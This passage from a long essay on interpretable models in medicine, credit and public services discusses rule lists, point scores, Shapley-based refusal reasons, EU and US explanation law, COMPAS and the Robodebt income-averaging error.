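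An expert can correct such a plot by hand. Suppose a patient's other features add up to a score of −2.2, which on its own means a 10% risk of death, and asthma contributes −0.5. The model then predicts a risk of 6%. Changing the asthma term to zero raises the prediction to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises it to 15%.

The data can't show which correction is right, because they contain too little about what happens to asthma patients without intensive care. The correction may also be incomplete, since the plot for wheezing, another feature in the model, may show part of the same pattern. Test accuracy can't settle the question either, because the asthma patients in the test set received the same care, so correcting the model could make it look worse. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the uncorrected model good for health insurers, who want to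 predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

The plots also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason as for those with asthma. A readable model helps only if someone asks the right question about each part of it, and these patterns went unnoticed in the original project even though its models were readable.

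Auditing a model gets harder as it grows. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. Their additive model performed about as well as boosted trees (AUC 0.783 versus 0.784), but it had more than 4,000 terms. For each patient, they sorted the terms by their contribution to the predicted risk. One patient's predicted risk was 93%, mainly because of frequent earlier stays, including 19 in the past year. A doctor can use that list, but an auditor looking for another problem like the one with asthma would still have thousands of plots to check.

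### A rule list and a point score

Doctors used readable models long before machine learning. The CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke or similar event.

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, learned an alternative from the insurance records of 12,586 patients, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year of their diagnosis. Their method considers many possible rule lists and favours short ones with few conditions. One of the resulting lists was:

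| Rule, in order | Stroke risk within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| Otherwise, transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Otherwise, narrowed or blocked carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% |
| Otherwise, altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Otherwise, 70 or younger | 4.6% |
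| Otherwise | 8.7% |

A doctor can follow this list without a computer and spot its oddities. It gives a 58-year-old with one-sided paralysis and no other listed condition a risk of 4.6%, but gives the same patient at 61 a risk of 58.9%. Such patients may be rare, since strokes often cause the paralysis and would usually appear in the record, but a doctor who met one would know to ignore the list.

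The lists had an average AUC of 0.756, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂ and 0.677 for its more detailed successor, CHA₂DS₂-VASc. A random forest reached 0.774, so the readable lists were only slightly less accurate. When Letham and colleagues trained on five different portions of the data, they got similar lists, which suggests that the lists are more stable than greedy trees. However, they tested the lists only on other patients from the same database, which gave the lists an advantage over the older scores, which were developed elsewhere.

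The 2HELPS2B score estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients monitored by electroencephalogram (EEG). These seizures often cause no visible symptoms, and monitoring is expensive. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) introduced the score because no validated method existed for combining the known risk factors. The score gives one point for each of four EEG findings, one for an earlier seizure, and two for brief rhythmic discharges that may themselves be seizures. A learning algorithm chose the points using 5,427 recordings.

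Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then tested it on 2,111 new patients at six centres:

| Score | Predicted seizure risk | Share of new patients who had seizures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 93% |

The score slightly underestimated the risk for patients with one or more points, but its overall calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit the researchers had set for clinical use. Its AUC was 0.804. In a separate comparison on recordings from the same research consortium, 2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.83 and a neural network had 0.85, so the simple score again performed almost as well as the more complex model.

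The validation study also found that one hour of EEG was enough to calculate a useful score. It recommends one hour of monitoring for patients who score 0, 12 hours for those who score 1, and at least 24 hours for the rest.

In January 2025, a Texas hospital system began to include the score and these recommendations in its EEG reports. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that average monitoring time fell by 22.5% for patients with scores of 0 to 2, none of whom had a seizure during monitoring. This was a small before-and-after study, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the drop. Doctors followed the recommendations only partly. Patients who scored 0 were still monitored for 16.4 hours on average, down from 22.4, although the recommendation was one hour.

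Some of the doctors may have had good reasons, because many of the low-risk patients monitored longest had suffered cardiac arrest, and the validation study had excluded such patients. Researchers are also studying whether the score can predict recovery of consciousness and death, but *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* cautions that such measures need careful validation before doctors use them for prognosis. Anyone can see how the points add up, but this doesn't show whether the score is valid for a different group of patients or a different outcome.

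### Warnings of deterioration

Many hospitals continuously score patients on ordinary wards to find those who are getting worse. Some use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which staff can calculate by hand by adding points for abnormal vital signs. Others use proprietary models, such as the Epic Deterioration Index from a large supplier of electronic records.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The AUC in the table measures how well each score predicted that one of these events would happen within 24 hours. The other columns show what would have happened if each score had raised an alarm at its high-risk threshold.

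| Score | Kind | AUC | Stays with an alarm | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Boosted trees | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary model | 0.828 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic index | Proprietary model | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
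| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

The boosted-tree model, eCART, clearly performed best. At the lower, moderate-risk threshold, eCART and NEWS each detected about 84% of deteriorations, but eCART raised an alarm for 20% of stays and NEWS for 32%. This difference matters because staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore them. The other two proprietary models did no better than NEWS, however, so a hospital that gives up a readable score doesn't necessarily gain accuracy.

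Some of the researchers had developed eCART, and they calculated its scores afterwards from the records, whereas the Epic and Rothman scores had been calculated in real time. Staff who saw a high score might have prevented the deterioration, making a correct warning look like a false alarm. However, the results were similar whether or not nurses at a campus received alerts on their phones.

Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead partly to boosting and partly to its dozens of extra inputs, including trends such as the highest breathing rate in the past day. They didn't give the same inputs to an explainable boosting machine or another transparent model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from using a model that people can't read.

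For a more accurate warning to help, staff must also act on it in time. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* notes that hundreds of hospitals use the Epic index, but few rigorous studies have measured whether warning scores improve patients' outcomes. A systematic review had found only one trial that randomised individual patients, and in that trial the warning score made no significant difference to transfers to intensive care.

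### Attention models on notes and records

Short rule lists and trees work poorly on clinical notes. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) compares models that predict deaths in hospital from the text of admission notes. BigBird, a transformer for long texts, had an AUC of 0.836. Logistic regression, which gives each term a fixed weight, reached 0.811, and an explainable boosting machine reached 0.765. An optimal decision tree reached only 0.510 after an hour of searching, barely better than guessing. CORELS and the method that produced the stroke rule list couldn't finish in a reasonable time.

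The recent evidence for attention is weaker on tables of diagnoses and test results. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three networks trained on hospital records: a recurrent network, the same network with an attention layer added, and a transformer. Adding attention brought no clear gain. The AUC for predicting death fell from 0.958 to 0.944, although another measure of accuracy rose slightly. Both recurrent networks predicted length of stay correctly about 58% of the time. The transformer did so only 24% of the time, probably because it had trained badly.

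Fan and colleagues also tested explanations of these networks. They multiplied comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, so an explanation scores high only if it does well on both measures. The best method combined attention weights with their gradients. Across the two networks with attention and three prediction tasks, it scored higher than random highlighting in all six comparisons and higher than integrated gradients in four. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the patient's actual values. LIME scored lower than random highlighting in three of its nine comparisons.

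Speed also matters when a hospital wants to check a model on all its patients. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining 137,778 predictions would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients took less time than LIME, and the gradient-weighted method was about 15 times as fast as integrated gradients.

These results support attention combined with gradients, but they don't extend to the raw attention weights that a heatmap usually shows, because Fan and colleagues didn't test those. They also note that earlier benchmarks on clinical data had mostly neglected attention methods.

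Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, included attention as a baseline on two databases of intensive-care stays. Their method explains a prediction by patterns that recur across patients, each consisting of a few measurements over a certain period. To test an explanation, they replaced the highlighted values with the patient's nearest other reading of the same measurement, which keeps the altered record realistic. Their method had the highest comprehensiveness on four of five networks, so attention did not give the best explanations for those four. However, this test favours their method because part of it learns from the effects of removing values.

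Tests of stability across training runs are even rarer. On discharge summaries, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention varied widely between networks for patients without diabetes. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) trained networks five times on data that included heart and brain recordings. It hid the 15% of each input that the network's explanation ranked highest, and measured how much the resulting loss of accuracy varied between runs:

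instability = standard deviation of the loss / average loss

Instability measured this way doesn't show whether the explanations agree. If one network highlights the start of a heart recording and another highlights the end, hiding the highlighted part might lower each network's AUC by 0.20. The instability would then be zero, although a doctor would see two different explanations.

A hospital that wants to show doctors raw attention weights has little evidence that the weights identify what drove a prediction, or that they would remain stable when the model is retrained.

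### What medical-device rules ask for

In the US, software that advises doctors can fall outside medical-device regulation if it meets several conditions. One, which Congress set in 2016, is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. A score like CHADS₂ fits this condition well because a doctor can add up the points herself.

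Warning systems are regulated more strictly. Edelson and colleagues report that 2022 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classed software as a medical device if it uses health records to detect deterioration and alert staff. By the time of their study, the FDA had cleared only two general warning scores, eCART and the Rothman Index, and had not formally vetted the widely used Epic index. eCART consists of boosted trees, so a model can evidently be cleared without being readable.

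The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body. Manufacturers must make such systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations.

Fan and colleagues write that regulations require a justification for each automated clinical decision, but these two provisions require less than that. Neither prescribes a type of model or a test of faithfulness.

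### Whether validation matters more

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Many people argue that hospitals should judge models in the same way, by testing them on new patients and measuring whether care improves. The comparison of warning scores supports this view, since testing showed that eCART did better than two other proprietary models, which did no better than a hand-calculated score. Testing can also expose faults in readable models that cannot be found by reading them. Letham and colleagues point out that in the original study of CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the estimated stroke risk was 9.6% for patients with 7 points but only 6.7% for those with 8.

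The pneumonia case is the strongest reply. The neural network did well on new patients because they had received the same care as the patients in the training data. Testing it at another hospital would have given the same reassurance if that hospital also sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A drug trial changes the treatment and observes the result, whereas a test on old records measures only how well a model predicts outcomes under the treatment patients had already received. A randomised trial of the network could have revealed the mistake, but some of the asthma patients in it might have died. Reading the rule-based model revealed the mistake before any patient was at risk.

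Warning scores could have a similar flaw. Most of the deteriorations in Edelson and colleagues' study were transfers to intensive care, which depend on staff decisions. If staff tend to overlook some kinds of patient, a model can learn to rate those patients as low risk. Testing the model against the same staff's decisions would miss the error unless the patients died on the ward. An auditor who could read the model might notice that a feature lowered the predicted risk when it should have raised it, then ask the doctors why.

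## Credit and other financial decisions

A doctor can check a risk score against the patient, but an applicant refused credit usually sees only a letter, which must give specific reasons. The lender must also show its supervisor that the model works, and notice if it stops working. This is difficult to notice because, as Sudjianto and Burakov note in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a lender usually learns who repaid only among the people it accepted. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, a test on past outcomes can't reveal the mistake.

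### What a refusal letter must contain

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes of this duty. It is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their records or correct errors.

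Regulation B and its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, set out the details. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, although the commentary states that more than four are unlikely to help. It also can't meet the requirement by listing the factors that lowered a credit score it bought from another company. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor affected the decision, so Ana's letter could give "debt" as a reason without mentioning the 40% limit.

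What the lender must tell Ben seems to depend on the order of its rules. The original rule list stops at his late payments and never checks his debt, so a letter that names only his late payments probably complies, even though his debt is also a sufficient reason for the decision.

In 2022 and 2023, the bureau published circulars on how the duty applies to complex algorithms. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately and specifically describe their actual reasons. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that guidance was generally non-binding and that it would reduce its own enforcement.

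The withdrawal did not change the Act, the regulation or the commentary, so a lender that uses boosted trees still has to give accurate reasons. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new circular, 2026-03, with much the same message. Liput may have meant the withdrawn circular 2022-03, since Shanklin and colleagues' later account of the bureau's changes does not mention 2026-03.

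The bureau also changed what the letters can achieve when it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B in April 2026. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend the harm. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the change takes effect on 21 July 2026 and that courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation. Lenders still cannot legally treat people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race.

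A faithful letter can help expose that kind of discrimination, but it does little to reveal proxies. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, as PYMNTS reports in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A letter could correctly give "rental history" as the reason for a refusal without showing the applicant whether the model uses it as a stand-in for race.

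Some states require more. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant with an error on file may find the data more useful than a list of reasons.

### Reasons from a point scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which give points for each characteristic and accept applicants whose total reaches a pass mark. To build one, the lender divides each feature into categories and calculates a weight of evidence for each category:

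weight of evidence = ln(share of defaulters in the category / share of non-defaulters in the category)

If 40% of defaulters had debt above 40% of income, compared with 10% of non-defaulters, the weight for that category is ln 4, or about 1.39. A logistic regression then multiplies the weights by coefficients that adjust for overlap between features. The lender converts the results into points, and everyone in a category gets the same points for it, regardless of the rest of their record.

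Suppose Ana applies to a lender with a pass mark of 60, where more points mean less risk. If the lender rejects her, the regulation's commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons to give her. The lender can pick the factors on which she scores furthest below applicants who only just passed, or those on which she scores furthest below applicants as a whole.

| Factor | Ana's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
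|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Savings | 8 | 20 | 22 |
| Late payments | 30 | 22 | 26 |
| Total | 48 | 62 | 73 |

Compared with those who barely passed, Ana loses 12 points on savings and 10 on debt. Compared with everyone, she loses 14 on savings and 15 on debt. Even for a model this simple, the main reason changes from savings to debt depending on the comparison, though a letter that gave both reasons would hide the difference. The letter doesn't have to tell Ana that she needs 12 more points or which changes would supply them, but she could work out both if she saw the whole card.

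An explainable boosting machine without two-feature terms works almost the same way, because the lender can take each curve's height for Ana and subtract its height for a passing applicant.

### Reasons from boosted trees

Boosted trees don't give each feature a fixed number of points that can be subtracted, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. A common solution is to use Shapley values. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, compares a rejected applicant with a reference applicant whom the lender would accept. The method divides the gap between their scores among the factors and reports those with the largest shares.

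In one example, a lender refuses credit-card applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. The length of one applicant's credit history accounts for about 60% of the gap between her score and the reference's, and her credit inquiries in the past 12 months account for about 31%. The researchers calculated a joint value for 12-month and 24-month inquiries because the two figures track each other closely. Sudjianto and Burakov similarly treat a credit card's balance, limit and utilisation (the share of the limit in use) as one factor, because changing only one of them would create a record that no applicant could have.

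Shanklin and colleagues show how this method can leave out the factors that matter most to an applicant. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The applicant is therefore 9.5 above the reference. Suppose that the lender refuses anyone more than 6 above it:

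| Factor | Shapley value | Distance above the reference if only this factor improves | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 6.5 | Refuse |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 7 | Refuse |
| Short history | 2 | 5.5 | Accept |
| High utilisation | 2 | 5.5 | Accept |

A letter giving two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Fixing either alone would not get the applicant the loan, but paying down the card would. The letter would also give her no reason to check the utilisation figure, which might be wrong.

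Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone does not work in general because, like leave-one-out, it would give both of Ben's problems a value of zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore treat the example as an objection that a lender has to answer, and do not offer a replacement rule. One answer would be to send both the reasons for the decision and the smallest set of changes that would reverse it.

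*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) calculates the least effort an applicant would need to qualify for approval, and recommends changes only to features that people can change. Past delinquency is often a true reason for a refusal, but applicants cannot change it.

The Shapley method also depends on the choice of reference. Shanklin and colleagues favour an applicant who only just passes, since the letter is supposed to explain why this application fell short. The Wells Fargo example instead used a reference with favourable values on every feature. Even applicants who only just pass can vary so much that the main reason depends on which of them are used. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov examined an applicant with a serious recent delinquency and utilisation of 53%. Her main reason for denial was delinquency when she was compared with a broad group who had narrowly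 passed, but utilisation when she was compared with those in the group whose payment histories were more like hers and whose utilisation averaged 27%.

Both answers describe the same model correctly. The narrower comparison is probably more useful to her because it shows how people with similar histories passed, but it makes her delinquency look less important than it was. A lender that could choose the comparison group for each applicant would also have a lot of freedom to choose the reasons it gives.

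Sudjianto and Burakov also warn against confusing a reason with evidence of risk. If an applicant's other details suggest a 10% chance of default and her credit-card use raises this to 20%, her odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. This evidence may help a credit analyst judge the case, but it doesn't explain why her score was lower than a passing applicant's.

### How accurate transparent models are on credit data

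These difficulties would be easier to avoid if a readable model predicted default as well as a black box. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran the best-known test of this, a competition using about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit. Rudin cites the competition in her argument against black boxes.

Rudin's team submitted a transparent model instead of the black box with explanations that FICO had asked for. The model sorted the features into ten groups, such as delinquency and inquiries, calculated a risk score for each group, and combined these into an overall risk. An applicant could see which groups had raised her risk and then look at the features inside them. The team found that the methods it compared differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance in a test on 2,000 applicants.

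The result is good evidence for using readable models on this kind of data. But the features were already summaries, such as the number of months since the last missed payment. The people who created them had done much of the work of finding useful patterns before the modelling began, so a complex model had less to add.

More recent comparisons, including the leaderboard ratings and the tests on 14 loan-default datasets described earlier, favour complex models. But those results count wins, so they don't show how much money a lender would lose by choosing the readable model.

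*Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) presents nuFormer, a transformer that the Brazilian bank Nubank trained on customers' raw transaction data. It raised the AUC for predicting default by 1.25% in relative terms, which would take an AUC of 0.800 to 0.810. Even a gain this small can matter because the system serves more than 100 million people.

### Models trained on transaction histories

Several other financial companies now train transformers on transactions. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from the bank Revolut that learn by filling in hidden parts of customers' banking records. The largest has a billion parameters, and the training data contain 24 billion events from 26 million people, according to *CADENCE* (2026). *TREASURE* (2025) presents a model from the card company Visa that learns to predict details of each cardholder's next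 transaction, such as the merchant and the amount. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) combines three kinds of payment data in one model.

After this training, a bank can adapt the same model to credit scoring, fraud detection and other tasks. Making the model larger doesn't help with every task. *CADENCE* reports that PRAGMA barely improved at detecting recurring payments when it was made a hundred times larger.

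These models are much harder to explain than a scorecard. Ostroukhov and colleagues get strong results by training a simple linear model on PRAGMA's output, a vector that summarises the customer's history. A lender could calculate exactly how much each entry in the vector added to Ana's risk, but "entry 212 was too high" is not a reason she could use. In nuFormer, a further network combines the transformer's vector with ordinary features, so a Shapley method could treat the whole vector as one factor. The letter might then give "transaction history" as the reason, which would be accurate but vague. The withdrawn 2023 circular suggested that even "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough.

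Attention weights over individual transactions would have the problems described in earlier sections, plus one specific to this task. Signs of financial trouble, such as slowly rising stress or later and later payments, can be spread over hundreds of transactions. Hiding any one of them may change little, and a heatmap might shade dozens of card payments without showing the trend that connects them. Someone would have to propose a reason in plain words, such as "income has fallen since March", and then alter all the relevant transactions together to check whether the model responds to it. This is possible, but each kind of reason would need its own research project, whereas the reasons for a scorecard's decision can be calculated by subtraction.

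### What supervisors expect

US supervisors don't prohibit any of these models. In April 2026, three banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinds a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance covers testing a model, checking that its design is sound, comparing its predictions with outcomes, and monitoring it in use. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

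The guidance's definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis. A loan policy that a manager wrote by hand would therefore not count as a model, though the same rules probably would if an algorithm such as CORELS had learned them from data. The guidance also excludes generative AI, but it is unclear whether this exclusion covers a transformer trained to predict a customer's next transaction, which a bank then uses to predict default.

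PYMNTS reports that the OCC has since begun giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The objection matters more now that the effects test is gone, because a supervisor who examines the model may be the only outsider able to notice a proxy.

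### The right to an explanation in the EU

EU data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Credit bureaus could once argue that they only calculated a score and that someone else made the decision. But in its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a company relies heavily on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

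In February 2025, CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, set out what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

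To explain a credit score, a company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The EU's top court suggested that a company could instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

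That suggestion works for Ana, who would learn that she could have had the loan with debt of 40%. It works for Ben only if the lender varies both of his problems at once, since varying just one would make that problem wrongly appear not to matter. The suggestion also goes further than the US rule, which lets a lender name a factor without saying how much change would have been enough.

A company can still try to protect its trade secrets, but it can't decide for itself that they outweigh the customer's rights. It has to give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the two. This partly answers Rudin's worry about secrecy, because a court can see a model that the public can't.

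The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. These systems must have documentation, human oversight, and output that users can interpret. Lenders must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. A person affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her that right.

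Most of these rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk duties for credit assessment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a few days before then postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants in the EU must rely mainly on data-protection law.

### Fraud detection

The AI Act's high-risk category for credit does not include systems that detect financial fraud. Similarly, in the US, declining a card payment in a shop generally does not trigger Regulation B's duty to give reasons. A bank must decide on a payment almost at once, and someone who asks why it blocked a payment may be the person attempting the fraud.

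Even a slow explanation method may be practical, because a bank can calculate the explanation after it has blocked a payment, and only for the payments it blocks. The model itself has to work in real time, which limits its size. *TREASURE* reports that Visa's transformer, which has only three layers, is fast enough.

The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against disclosing how a fraud detection model works. Rudin's reply to worries about gaming doesn't work here, because fraudsters can avoid detection without becoming honest. If a bank disclosed that it blocks payments above €500 from new devices, they would keep their payments below that limit.

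However, keeping a fraud model's rules secret may mostly affect honest people. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a model blocks 80% of fraudulent payments and 0.5% of legitimate ones. Out of a million payments, it blocks 800 fraudulent ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about six in seven blocked payments are legitimate. The customers who made them mostly need a quick way to confirm who they are, which the bank can offer without revealing its rules. The bank's investigators have more reason to see the full explanation, because they have to decide which cases to pursue and can learn from the false alarms.

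The case for secrecy is weaker when a bank closes an account or refuses a loan because it suspects fraud. The customer can't reverse either decision by confirming a payment on her phone, and if the suspicion comes from a mistake in her records, she needs to know enough to correct it.

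## Welfare, justice and other public services

Unlike a loan applicant, who can try another lender after a refusal, a person on welfare can't choose a different welfare office and a defendant can't choose a different court. Public decisions therefore need a route to appeal. An agency must justify both the rule and its application, because it acts under a law and its rules bind people who never agreed to them. Citizens may need to see how a model works, why the agency uses it and how to challenge the result, but an agency can disclose one of these and withhold the others.

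### Predicting who will reoffend

COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to judge the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) explain in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that it draws on 137 questionnaire items, including one on how hard the defendant finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. Northpointe, which created COMPAS, groups the answers into subscales such as "history of violence" and combines these with the defendant's age. It keeps the weights secret, so defendants can't check how their scores were calculated.

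The news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and Angelino and colleagues used them to test CORELS, their algorithm for finding the best short rule list. One of the resulting lists predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
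3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Across ten test sets, lists like this correctly classified 66.5% of defendants on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a score of 5 or more counts as a "yes". The difference is well within the variation between test sets. Both methods misclassified about a third of defendants, which is a reason to hesitate before using either.

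A defence lawyer could quickly find grounds to challenge this list. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will reoffend and that a 19-year-old woman with no record won't. If the man has five prior offences, the rule that fires is still based on his age and sex, so these are the stated reason, although his record alone would have led to the same prediction. COMPAS may contain something equally objectionable, but the lawyer has no way to find it.

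ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias after finding that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly labelled high-risk, as Braun, Constantaras and colleagues recount in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. Northpointe rejected the charge, using a different definition of fairness. Angelino and colleagues' lists are readable, but that did not make them fairer by ProPublica's measure, as they also have a much higher rate of false alarms for black defendants. But since the list above uses only age, sex and prior offences, a critic at least knows that the gap must come from those.

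ProPublica also claimed that being black raised a defendant's COMPAS score even after accounting for age and criminal history. Its analysis assumed that the score falls by the same amount with each year of age, as Northpointe's documentation indicates. Rudin and colleagues tested this assumption by looking at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with almost no criminal history. These scores would lie on a straight line if the documentation were right, but the general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. After subtracting this curve from the scores, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

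Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction is uncertain, because they had no data for two of the five subscales and only Northpointe can check the result. It also does not change the gap in false alarms, which anyone can count without knowing the formula. They reply that a model based on age alone has as large a gap. Publishing the formula would have immediately settled the argument about age, but not the one about what counts as fair.

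Rudin and colleagues also found many defendants with long criminal records and low scores. They couldn't tell whether the cause was a typing mistake, a miscalculation or the design of the score. Some people have received wrong scores because of errors in their records and had no way to get them corrected after the decision. Such errors can also make a transparent score wrong, and in one case this led to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail. However, the rule list needs only three facts about a defendant, and the defendant can check all of them.

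### Simple rules that were wrong

Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records used in the Robodebt scheme covered the whole year. The government therefore divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported while on benefits, the government claimed a debt.

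Suppose Ana studies for half the year and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns. She earns nothing in those months and reports no income. She then works for the other half of the year and earns A$26,000. The averaging rule spreads that income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the government appears to have overpaid her by A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was studying. She gets a bill for A$6,500, although every report she made was correct.

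The rule is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed it for the later public inquiry, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

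Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its published summary, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, states that averaging, as used, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission calling the scheme "crude and cruel". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

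By the standards of the earlier sections, this model is about as transparent as a model can be. The calculation is simple division, and a letter that set it out would be a completely faithful explanation. The error was in how its one input was interpreted, since an average isn't what anyone earned in a given fortnight. Outsiders also had to work out what the government was doing. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, but he recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

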